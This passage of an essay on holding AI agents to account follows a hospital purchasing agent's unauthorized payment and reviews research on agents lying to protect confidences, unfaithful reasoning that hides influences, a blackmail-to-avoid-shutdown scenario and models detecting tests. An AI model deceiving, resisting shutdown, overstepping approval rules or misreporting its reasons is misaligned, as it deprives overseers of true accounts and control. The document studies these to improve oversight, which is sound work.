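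Smith and Asher (1980), in *Organizational Accounts*, note that a business may describe a fall in profits differently to investors, customers, competitors, union officials and junior staff, because these groups have different expectations and different amounts of power. They also argue that only audiences with power over an organisation's existence are likely to receive an account. If that is right, a hospital's auditor will get a careful account of the 12,000-euro payment even if nobody plans much for it, and the ward manager may get nothing.

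Some phrases suit every audience, but only because they discourage further questions. Scott and Lyman observe that "family problems" can answer why somebody is depressed, drinks too much or has not married. Listeners cannot claim not to understand the phrase, so they stop asking, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. "A technical error" ends questions about software in the same way.

### Five styles, from intimate to frozen

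The wording of an account also affects whether people accept it. Scott and Lyman borrow five styles of speech from the linguist Martin Joos and rank them by how close the speakers are. The last column of the table describes the hospital's payment in each style.

| Style | Who uses it | Scott and Lyman's example | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Couples and very close friends | A wife turns down her husband's advances with one word, which he understands to mean that she is tired and still loves him | No suitable version; nobody at the hospital is this close to the agent |
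| Casual | Equals and insiders, who leave out what they all know | A drug user explains a naked run through the park by saying, in slang, that they were high | "Stale approval. Didn't check the date." |
| Consultative | People who are unsure how much the listener knows and supply background as they talk | A marijuana smoker answers a warning by citing a published report on addiction | "Large payments need a second approval. The agent relied on an old one, which the approver had withdrawn." |
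| Formal | Someone addressing more than about six people, or a person of fixed rank | A defendant speaks to a judge | "On Thursday the agent paid 12,000 euros without the second approval that the hospital requires." |
| Frozen | Strangers on either side of a barrier, often with words prepared in advance | A prisoner of war answers every question with name, rank and number | "We are aware of an issue with a payment and are reviewing it." |

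People may reject an account they would otherwise accept if its style is wrong. Scott and Lyman give the example of a child who swears while explaining that a fight at school was self-defence. The teacher may forgive the fight but punish the swearing. A listener who wants to discredit the speaker can also object to the language, and the speaker must then account for both the act and the language.

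An agent built on a language model can write in any of these styles, so its usual mistake is choosing the wrong one. Claude sounded too much like a friend when it told William Baude that he was right to be angry. Companies tend to make the opposite mistake and use frozen text, because it is cheap and lawyers can check it once, but readers cannot ask it follow-up questions. The consultative style is the best default, since an agent seldom knows how much its reader knows. An agent writing a message cannot see the nods and frowns that show a speaker what to add, so it should keep the first answer short and invite questions.

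### Formal, situated and natural accounts

Style is about wording. *Holding AI to Account* sorts accounts by how much they depend on the situation in which people give them.

A formal account, such as the minutes of a meeting, stands on its own, and different people can use it at different times, but it is hard to adapt to a particular reader. ("Formal" here is unrelated to Scott and Lyman's formal style.) A situated account is made for one listener at one moment. People give one when asked, when they suspect somebody has misread what they are doing, or as a commentary while they work. If the listener looks puzzled, the speaker can try again. Natural accountability requires no statement, because the conduct already makes sense to people with the same training. For example, a radiologist who compares two views of a breast doesn't have to tell a colleague why.

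Real documents mix these types. The form that British radiologists fill in during breast screening goes into the medical record as a formal account. But the first radiologist's comment on it, which may be just one word such as "new", is meant for the second radiologist. Garfinkel noticed that a psychiatric clinic's records looked deficient to outsiders but adequate to staff. Similarly, the hospital's purchasing team may understand a log entry that the auditor cannot.

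### What the screening tool could not supply

The computer-aided tool the radiologists tried was a prototype meant to replace the first of the two human readers. Its screen showed the original mammograms above copies on which the tool had marked suspicious areas.

A human first reader gives some grounds for a verdict, but the tool gave only the verdict. The radiologist therefore had to work out what might have caused each marker and then explain why it did or did not matter, work that a human colleague's note would have saved. One radiologist looked at a whole row of markers and concluded that "they're all on innocent things".

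Over time the radiologists built up what the researchers call a "biography" of the system, a stock of remembered cases from which they predicted how it would behave. They could draw on physics and breast anatomy to read an X-ray, but they didn't know how the tool worked and could only remember what it had marked, so their improvised accounts of it could mislead. Someone who has learned that markers near the edge of the film are usually artefacts may dismiss one that is on a tumour. If the developers update the software, its errors may change while the radiologist's rule of thumb stays the same.

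The tool brought no improvement in real-world settings, and nobody adopted it. The researchers attribute this partly to its inability to account for its behaviour, but it also raised many false alarms, and the fieldwork cannot separate the two causes. *Holding AI to Account* argues that even a more accurate tool would have needed to give reasons, because accuracy varies between types of lesion and can drift, and because radiologists have to justify their own decisions and need material for doing so. The last argument applies directly to AI agents, since a supervisor who has to justify an agent's payment to the head of finance needs a better reason than "the agent approved it".

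The paper also proposes replacing private memories with a shared, searchable history of the system's past cases, including how each turned out. If a search finds no similar case, the radiologist should treat the system's verdict with more caution. A hospital that records every payment already has most of what it needs to build such a history for its purchasing agent.

### Accounts offered while the system works

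A system can also offer an account before anyone is puzzled. Button and Dourish (1996), in *Technomethodology*, wanted systems to do this continuously, so that people could use the accounts as "a resource for improvised and contextualised action". Dourish had earlier based the idea on descriptions "causally connected" to what the system does, so that they change when its activity does.

The causal connection between a display and the work it reports is the valuable part. A progress bar that runs on a timer lacks this connection, even if it looks the same as one that moves as files are copied. An agent's commentary on its own work is a doubtful account, because the model could generate the same sentences whatever the other software was doing. A display driven by the software that passes data to the agent would be better. At 10:41 on the Thursday of the payment, it could have shown "second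 approval: given, Monday".

Few employees would have spotted the date in the minute before the agent paid, but staff could still have compared the display with the agent's later account.

### Taking questions

A first account rarely contains everything the forum needs. Cranefield and Oren doubt that a human reader would have the time or attention to analyse the agent's whole record, so they suggest a focused answer that the two sides refine through questions. They describe three kinds of question: requests for further information, questions about why something happened, and questions about what would have happened if the agent had known something else or followed another rule. The hospital can usually answer a request for detail from the record. Answering a why-question also requires the rule that applied. A what-if question is about events that never took place, so the record alone can seldom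 answer it.

Their earthquake story shows that a questioner may have to ask several questions, and ask more than one robot, to get a full explanation. When the human operator asks why the supplies are late, the supply robot sends its planned route. The operator asks why it did not take a shorter route, and it replies that a rescue robot was blocking the path. The operator then asks the rescue robot, learns that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue, and accepts this. But the detour explains only one hour of the delay. When the operator asks about the rest, the supply robot reports the obstacle that was missing from its map.

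The operator asks why the robot did not request an aerial survey, though many people would just call the outcome bad luck. The robot cites the one-day rule on the age of its map. The rule also required a mission priority above 5, which this mission had.

Both robots had acceptable answers, but the rule was at fault. The operator could see this because the supply robot gave the exact conditions and the age of the map. The answer "A survey was not justified" would have been true under the rule but would have hidden the problem.

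The operator then lowers the limit and postpones the drones' maintenance without asking any what-if questions, such as whether a survey would have found the obstacle in time or what would happen to drones that missed their maintenance checks. After drones fail, the operator's supervisor asks for an account, finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician, and makes such consultation compulsory.

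### What counts as a valid reply

Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, had earlier proposed a definition of a valid reply. The two sides first agree which questions are in scope, how far back they may reach, and how soon the agent must answer. Let *τ* be the part of the agent's record that is relevant to question *q*, and let *σ(q)* be an answer to it. A reply that gives this answer with a set of reasons *R*, taken from the record, is valid if

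$$\tau\models\sigma(q)\quad\text{and}\quad\tau\setminus R\not\models\sigma(q)$$

where ⊨ means "establishes" and *τ* \ *R* is the record without those reasons. In words, the record has to establish the answer, and it must no longer do so once the reasons are taken out. If the record establishes no answer, the valid reply is that the question cannot be answered.

Suppose the auditor asks why the agent treated the invoice as approved, and the reply is that the status the agent read showed an approval. This reply is valid because the record would not establish the answer without the entry for that status. A reply that gave the ward's low stock as its only reason would fail, because the record would still establish the answer without the stock check. Under the definition, a reply fails if the record would establish the answer just as well with all of the reply's reasons removed.

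The test doesn't guarantee a complete reply, though. Suppose the auditor asks whether the payment broke the rule. The answer depends on the amount, which was above 10,000 euros, and on the withdrawn approval. A reply that cited only the amount would pass the test despite omitting the withdrawal, and so would a reply that attached the whole record. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not fully specify which reasons to give, and they expect further questions to fill the gaps. A designer could add a second test, that the reasons establish the answer by themselves, and have the agent leave out any reason that neither test requires.

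An agent should reply "cannot be answered" only when the record contains no answer. If the agent has the answer but may not share it, it should give a different reply.

### When one audience may not know what another may

Suppose the approver withdrew approval because the hospital had begun to investigate the supplier for overcharging. The auditor needs to know this, but the ward manager speaks to the supplier every week and could carelessly reveal the investigation. If the ward manager asks why the approver withdrew approval, an agent that knows the reason has to choose between answering fully and keeping the investigation secret.

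*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested how agents handle this kind of conflict. In a simulated company, employees have their AI agents divide up two tasks. Each task needs one of the two data scientists, Alice and Carol, and Bob has to work on the first. Private messages show that Alice and Carol both refuse to work with Bob after repeated harassment and sexist comments, and that they want this kept confidential. Both are also much better prepared for Bob's task than for the other. The agent chairing the discussion presses anyone who turns down a task to name "the actual obstacle".

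Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the task with Bob. The researchers did not tell any agent to deceive. They ran nine models ten times each and focused on the seven whose reasoning text they could read.

Of the 140 agents that represented Alice or Carol in those runs, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

- 41 made false claims, for instance that Alice was well prepared for the other task.
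- 66 made no false claim but presented some true consideration as if it were their reason.
- 28 did neither. Most of these declined to explain.

Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, so the misleading reasons often failed even to get the work assigned.

Instructions about confidentiality made the agents less likely to reveal that their employee was avoiding Bob, but more likely to mislead someone. With no such instruction, 71 per cent revealed it, compared with 29 per cent under a general instruction and 1 per cent under a strict one. The share of agents that misled nobody fell from 38 per cent with no instruction to 20 per cent with a general one and 21 per cent with a strict one.

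Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf, but false claims remained about as common. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the agent had acknowledged in its reasoning text that the claim was false before making it, and in 18 of those it went on to argue the doubt away. This may explain why the instruction had little effect, since an agent that has persuaded itself that a claim is "not a lie" can make the claim and still appear to obey.

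Good behaviour in one setting also did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment. In a variant, a colleague asked Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob was free. The meeting was easy to move, but in 8 of 10 runs the model presented it as fixed and used it to avoid Bob. The variant used the strict confidentiality instruction, which may account for part of the difference.

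All of this comes from one scenario, and the researchers had deliberately closed the exits. They told the agents not to hand the decision to anyone else and took the only other data scientist off the project. The rates may be much lower where an agent can refer the question to a person, which is a good reason for the hospital to provide one. It should also give the agent a rule for each kind of incomplete answer:

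- Declining openly is acceptable when the agent has a duty of confidence. It should say that there is a reason, that it is not giving it, and who can decide whether the listener may know. It should never pretend that the reason is unknown.
- A partial reason is acceptable if it really contributed to the decision, the agent says that there is more, and the missing part would not change what the listener ought to do.
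- A false reason is never acceptable. Nor is a true fact that stands in for the real reason, because it leaves the listener with the same false belief.

Scott and Lyman describe two ways of avoiding an account. One is mystification, which means hinting at reasons one cannot reveal, and the other is referring the questioner to somebody else. Declining openly combines the two, so it is honest only if that other person can deal with the request and whoever judges the conduct gets the full reason.

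A refusal can itself reveal the secret. Some agents in the experiment wrote that "the pairing" was a problem. That did not name Bob, but he was the other person on the task and could read the channel. The agents had tended to check their messages for names and not for what a reader could infer. The lie about Alice's preparation could put her in charge of work she was not ready for, though a human assistant might tell a kind lie here and many people would forgive it. It is safer to make refusals routine, and the routine has to exist before there is a secret to protect. If the company always collects such preferences privately, Bob learns nothing from Alice's silence.

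### The payment, for the ward manager and for the auditor

The hospital can follow the same approach by never sharing approvers' reasons with wards. If it is investigating the supplier, the ward manager could then receive this:

> On Thursday the purchasing agent paid 12,000 euros for your ward's supplies, although the approver had withdrawn the second approval the day before. The agent had not seen the withdrawal, but it relied on a three-day-old approval without checking for a newer one. This was the hospital's mistake, not yours. Your ward had two days of stock left when the agent checked on Thursday morning, so please tell the finance office today if you might run short. We do not share approvers' reasons with wards, but the head of finance can consider an exception. The head of finance stands by this message and will show you the payment entries if you want to dispute anything in it.

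The auditor needs to judge the hospital's controls as well as the payment:

> At 10:42 on Thursday the purchasing agent paid an invoice for 12,000 euros. The hospital requires a valid second approval for payments above 10,000 euros. The approver had withdrawn that approval on Wednesday because of a confidential investigation into the supplier's prices, so the payment broke the rule. At 10:41 the agent had read a status dated Monday that showed the approval as given, and it did not check for a newer one. It looked at the ward's stock only at 10:47, so low stock was not a reason for the payment. Its instructions set no maximum age for an approval, and the payment system let it submit payments of any size. Management accepts responsibility for both conditions and for the payment. Nobody has yet established whether the agent paid other invoices on withdrawn approvals. The full record is attached,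 and the head of finance stands by this statement.

The ward manager's shorter version can leave out details that are in the auditor's version, but it should not contradict that version or the record. The head of finance can check this line by line.

Then the questions start. The approver will probably want to know whether the agent saw the withdrawal and paid anyway:

> No. The record of what the agent read contains one approval status, which it read at 10:41 on Thursday. That status was dated Monday and showed your approval as given. Your withdrawal appears only in the approval system's entries.

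The auditor may ask why the agent checked the stock five minutes after paying, and whether it was looking for an excuse:

> The record contains no reason for the check. The text the agent generated before paying does not mention stock. We could ask the agent now, but nothing in the record would confirm its answer.

This leaves the auditor's suspicion in place, which is better than removing it with a guess.

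The auditor might also ask whether a one-day limit on approvals would have prevented the payment:

> The limit would have prohibited the payment, because the approval was dated Monday and the agent paid on Thursday. We cannot tell from the record whether the agent would have obeyed the limit. We will submit the same invoice in a test system before we introduce the limit. We also have to count how many valid payments the limit would have delayed.

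## Checking whether the account is true

The hospital's head of finance can check most of the account by opening the payment record. It shows that the invoice was for 12,000 euros, that the approval was three days old, and that the agent looked at the ward's stock only after paying. But no entry confirms the hospital's statement to the ward manager that the agent "relied on" the old approval. The record shows that the agent read the approval and then paid, but the agent might have paid without it.

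The head of finance therefore has three questions to ask, and each needs its own test:

- Does the account match the record of events? Compare every statement in it with an entry.
- Does it name the factors that produced the act? Change something the account leaves out, and see whether the agent behaves differently.
- Would the act have changed if the stated reason had been absent? Remove that reason, repeat the task many times, and compare how often the act recurs.

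Comparing the account with the record comes first because it takes little effort and can settle the question without an experiment. The agent paid at 10:42 and checked the stock at 10:47, so low stock cannot have been its reason for paying. If the agent had checked at 10:35, low stock could have been its reason, but the times would not have proved that it was.

The comparison has to use the original entries, because an account can agree perfectly with a report of the run that is itself wrong. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) evaluates written narratives of what agents did, and it scores a narrative's match to a structured report of the run separately from its match to the run itself. It also scores whether the narrative covers everything essential, since an account can be accurate line by line and still leave out the withdrawal.

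Finding omitted factors is harder, because an agent may have read hundreds of things before it acted. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark for methods that rank the earlier parts of a run, such as instructions, tool outputs and stored memories, by how much they contributed to an act. The hospital could use such a ranking to choose which parts to vary.

### Rerunning the payment

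For the rerun, the hospital copies the agent, its instructions and everything it read that Thursday into a test system where no money moves. It runs the task 100 times, because the same model can act differently on the same input. Then it changes one thing and runs the task another 100 times. Assume that the invoice was due on the day the agent paid it. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

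| What the hospital changed | Payments in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 |
| The second approval appears as withdrawn | 3 |
| The second approval carries Thursday's date instead of Monday's | 95 |
| The invoice is due in four weeks | 58 |
| The ward has 60 days of stock instead of two | 91 |

The effect of a factor is the difference between two rates of payment, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs *n*:

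$$\Delta = p_1-p_2 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the approval this gives 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89, give or take 0.06, so the agent did rely on it. Nobody can replay Thursday, but even if all three payments made without an approval would also have been made with one, the approval was necessary for about 89 of every 92 payments.

A fresher date made a difference of only 0.03, with a margin of 0.07. An agent that ignores dates would produce a result like this, so it supports the hospital's admission that the agent overlooked this one. With only 100 runs, though, we can't rule out an effect of up to ten percentage points. The stock row is a control because the agent reads the stock after it has paid, so the difference between 91 and 92 must be chance.

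Moving the due date unexpectedly cut the payments from 92 to 58, so time pressure contributed. What the hospital told the ward manager and the auditor about the approval was true, but it didn't mention the time pressure to either of them, and it should.

A rerun can mislead when an act has two causes, each sufficient alone. If the agent would also pay any supplier on a trusted list, removing the approval changes nothing, even though the approval was a good reason to pay. To see a difference, the hospital would have to remove both the approval and the supplier's place on the list.

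The agent may also notice that it is being tested. In the security incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes to a misconfiguration. Anthropic later recreated one of the scenarios for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rerun's results to the real world. The hospital should use realistic invoices and search the agent's text for remarks about being tested.

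### What models leave out

Researchers have used a version of this test on language models for years, mostly with exam questions. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and see whether it switches to that answer. If it does, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models, now long obsolete, followed cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, then gave step-by-step explanations that never mentioned the cue. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which generate extended reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning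 Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 in its own test, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The training seems to have helped, but a reader of that reasoning would still have missed many influences on the answers.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and in 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with a range from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

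Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This should worry anyone who uses an agent with a memory. If the purchasing agent paid an invoice partly because its notes showed that it had paid a similar one last month, its explanation may well not mention the notes.

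These percentages depend on how they were measured as well as on the model. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently changed the rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with Young's hints (74.8 per cent) than with Anthropic's (39 per cent), probably in part because Young's were more explicit. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single rate, and no rate from exam questions applies to an agent that pays invoices.

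The working and the visible answer can also differ. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched each separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared in the working but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

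The search was crude, since it counted the word "source" anywhere in the text as acknowledging a hint in the question's metadata. Nobody had asked these models to account for their answers either, so a model that gave only an answer was hardly concealing anything. But a manager who reads only the agent's messages doesn't see its working, which is a good reason to keep the working in the record. Even the working is incomplete, including when researchers haven't planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified biased answers to ordinary questions without disclosing the bias.

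### Reasons that make no difference

An explanation can also cite a reason that had no effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked for such reasons in a simulated scenario where AI models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to save themselves from a shutdown. They took four reasoning models and 20 runs from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence of the working, they cut the text off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few lines later, so the researchers kept deleting until it stayed away. They then compared the outcomes *A* with and without the sentence *S*:

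$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid S\text{ absent throughout})\;\big\|\;p(A\mid S\text{ present})\,\big]$$

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when removing the sentence changes nothing. For sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" it was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

An investigator would probably have quoted the line about survival first, and it would have passed any check of the times because the model generated it before the act. The same caution applies to the hospital's record, where the text citing the approval dates from before the payment. That text makes the approval a more likely reason than the stock, but only the rerun showed that the approval mattered.

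Macar and colleagues also found that replacing sentences by hand tended to have small and unstable effects, while replacements the model generated itself had much larger ones. An investigator who edits an agent's reasoning and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that the reason did not affect what the agent did. It is safer to change what the agent reads, as the hospital did with the approval status.

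So far this is a gloomy picture, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a useful corrective. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

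$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent.

Averages are of little use to someone who has to judge one payment. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, scoring 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent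 for predicting diabetes. An account of a broken rule is probably more like the dilemmas than the diabetes predictions.

The hospital can also have the agent propose the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for a small edit to the input that would flip their answer, then checks whether it does. If the purchasing agent replies that a withdrawn approval would have stopped it, the second row of the table confirms that. If it replies that an older date would have stopped it, the hospital needs to do one more rerun to check.

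### Explaining an error after hearing the answer

Most accounts come after somebody has pointed out a mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied how models explain their choices in that situation. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers, then told them the correct matches and asked what had led them to their choices. This produced 603 explanations.

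DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. When it saw the answers without any context, it was also the least accurate model and the most confident. Only 23 per cent of its matches were correct (guessing would give 33 per cent), but its average stated confidence was 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 was less confident and got 94 per cent right.

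Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of how the model reached its judgment, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that an eloquent diagnosis does not indicate good judgment. The diagnosis may still be true. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, so "I stereotyped" may well be a correct description of its error. To test that, Lee would have had to rewrite the teenager's answer in a casual style and see whether the guesses changed.

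Some sessions included a reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience. The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63 to 84 per cent but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek, the model that most often named the problem afterwards. The study used only three texts on one topic, and every session started from scratch, so DeepSeek could not apply what it had written.

An agent's confidence is no better a guide than its contrition to whether its account is true. For three of the six models, higher stated confidence went with wrong answers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes the general danger that an explanation can score well on every measure of quality and still be wrong about what it describes. The auditor should give no weight to an agent's assurance that it is "certain" why it paid.

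### Training models to confess

Models might give truer accounts if their developers rewarded them for it, but a single reward for good work also discourages admitting bad work. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to produce a confession after its main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they rewarded honesty separately from the task. Confessing to a shortcut therefore did not lower the model's reward for the task. The trained model rarely failed to report its misbehaviour.

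That is an achievement, but it mostly concerns whether the account matches events. An agent can accurately confess that it skipped a check and still invent its reason for skipping it. Rewarding true reasons would be harder because the grader would need to know what caused the behavior, perhaps by rerunning the agent.

Researchers have also trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest "personality" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switches it off while the model does its ordinary work, so the honesty training cannot change how the model behaves on the task. OpenAI's method could in theory make the model worse at the task, because it trains the same weights that do the work.

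In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show that without any such reward, the share of failures a model admits can vary widely between repeats of the same training. They took a small model that already reported some of its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

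Even tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations could change how often the small model admitted failure. This variation shrank when the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, though it then solved fewer puzzles. Larger models varied in how often they admitted failure too, but their ability to solve the puzzles also varied more.

After a software update, the hospital's agent might pay invoices as well as before but report its failures half as often, and no test of payments would reveal the change. The hospital can measure this by giving each new version tasks it cannot complete, such as paying an invoice with a missing account number, and counting how often the agent reports that it failed.

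### Reading internal activity

All these tests use what a model reads and writes. Developers can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The need for this is growing, because the hospital has less to check when a model writes down less of its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

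*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to read activations. One language model translates an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have captured much of the information in the activation. Anthropic has used the method during safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the results suggested that the models believed they were being tested more often than they said. A vendor could use it to find out whether the purchasing agent believed the hospital's rerun was a test.

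The translations are weaker evidence than their fluent English suggests. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, they can contain false claims, and they depend on which layer of the network the researchers read. An investigator should look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations was becoming more urgent.

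Most hospitals could not use them anyway, because only the vendor can see the activations of a closed model. If the vendor may be partly at fault, the hospital would be asking it to provide evidence about its own conduct.

### Does a forum need the real cause?

All this checking takes a lot of resources, and much of it is unnecessary if, as Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Follow the Norm*, a forum judges the explanation an actor offers. Even a reason the agent made up afterwards would show which norms it treats as good reasons, and could lead an auditor to the training data behind them.

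Their experiment tests whether reasons can be traced back in this way. They fine-tuned three models (LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B), which means training them further on a small set of examples. One version of each learned from rules of thumb about fairness and cheating that Americans might recognise from online advice forums. Another learned from reversed rules written by a different model. The models then had to choose an action and justify it in 100 dilemmas, such as whether to conceal or reveal that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism. Two of the researchers sorted 180 justifications from each model without knowing which version had produced them.

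The original LLaMA mostly cited safety rules or moral principles, about 40 per cent each. After training on the reversed rules, 85 per cent of its justifications appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Pixtral's share rose to about 65 per cent, though many of its replies were incoherent. Qwen mostly did not shift this way, and about 70 per cent of its reasons remained moral. Instructions could override the training. Even the retrained LLaMA gave only moral reasons when told to be honest and fair, and the original LLaMA appealed to self-interest 85 per cent of the time when told to do the opposite.

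The shift supports their claim, but some of it may be due to style, because the reversed examples were also 2.3 times longer and used a much larger vocabulary.

Older work on people supports the argument too. If motives are phrases that an audience accepts, as Mills thought, it makes little sense to ask whether they are accurate. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a more direct reason in 1977. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying common theories about what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Courts and employers still hold people to account, so the argument is that software shouldn't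 have to meet a higher standard.

Mayne and colleagues ran something close to the onlooker comparison on models. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the study's score. A model's explanations seem to contain some information about the model that outsiders lack, but a well-informed onlooker could provide most of what they offer.

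An excuse makes a causal claim, so it also has to be checked for truth. If a driver blames the brakes for a crash, the insurer will have them inspected however sincere the driver sounds. "The agent paid because the status showed an approval" is a causal claim too. If it is false, the hospital will repair the approval system and the agent will keep paying.

Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason to check such claims, and they found the effect of position by experiment. The hospital can give its agent the same case a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs, which nobody could do with a shopper. Nguyen and colleagues also used a comparison, and learned where the reasons came from by changing the training and watching the reasons change. They warn that the models trained on reversed rules gave explicit, consistent justifications, which are harder to contest than muddled ones. A forum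 that judged only the reasons offered would therefore do worst against those models.

Their argument is stronger for justifications. Suppose the hospital allowed payments without a second approval whenever a ward had less than a day's stock. The hospital could then decide whether a payment was permissible by checking the stock, whatever the agent's reason for paying. But it would still need to check the claim that "the agent paid because the ward was running out", since an agent that broke no rule only by luck may break one next time.

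The hospital should therefore test the causal claims on which an excuse depends and mark the rest as untested. After its reruns, it could send the auditor this addition:

> We repeated the task 100 times in a test system, giving the agent the information it had on Thursday, and the agent paid 92 times. When the status showed the approval as withdrawn, it paid 3 times, so we believe the old approval was a cause of the payment. When the invoice was not due for four weeks, it paid 58 times. So the due date also contributed, which our first statement did not mention. We do not know why the agent ignored the date of the approval. Its own explanation is in the record, but we have not been able to confirm it.

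## Measuring whether people accept the account

The hospital's statement about the 12,000-euro payment now agrees with the record, and the hospital's reruns support the causes it names, but the approver may still refuse it. Scott and Lyman say that people honour an account when they treat the matter as settled and the relationship goes back to normal. A designer can measure this by showing people an account and asking whether they accept it, but it is harder to judge how much weight to give their answers.

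### Two grounds for refusal

When people refuse an account, Scott and Lyman write, they find it either illegitimate or unreasonable.

An account is illegitimate if the harm outweighs it. People may forgive someone who accidentally lets a pet turtle drown, but not so easily someone who is equally careless with a baby. "The status was out of date" might excuse a double order of printer paper, but would not excuse a wrong dose of insulin. An account is also illegitimate if people in that setting don't accept that kind of motive. A drug user's justification may convince bohemian friends but fail in court, and "we were trying a faster method" might satisfy engineers at a start-up but not a hospital's auditor.

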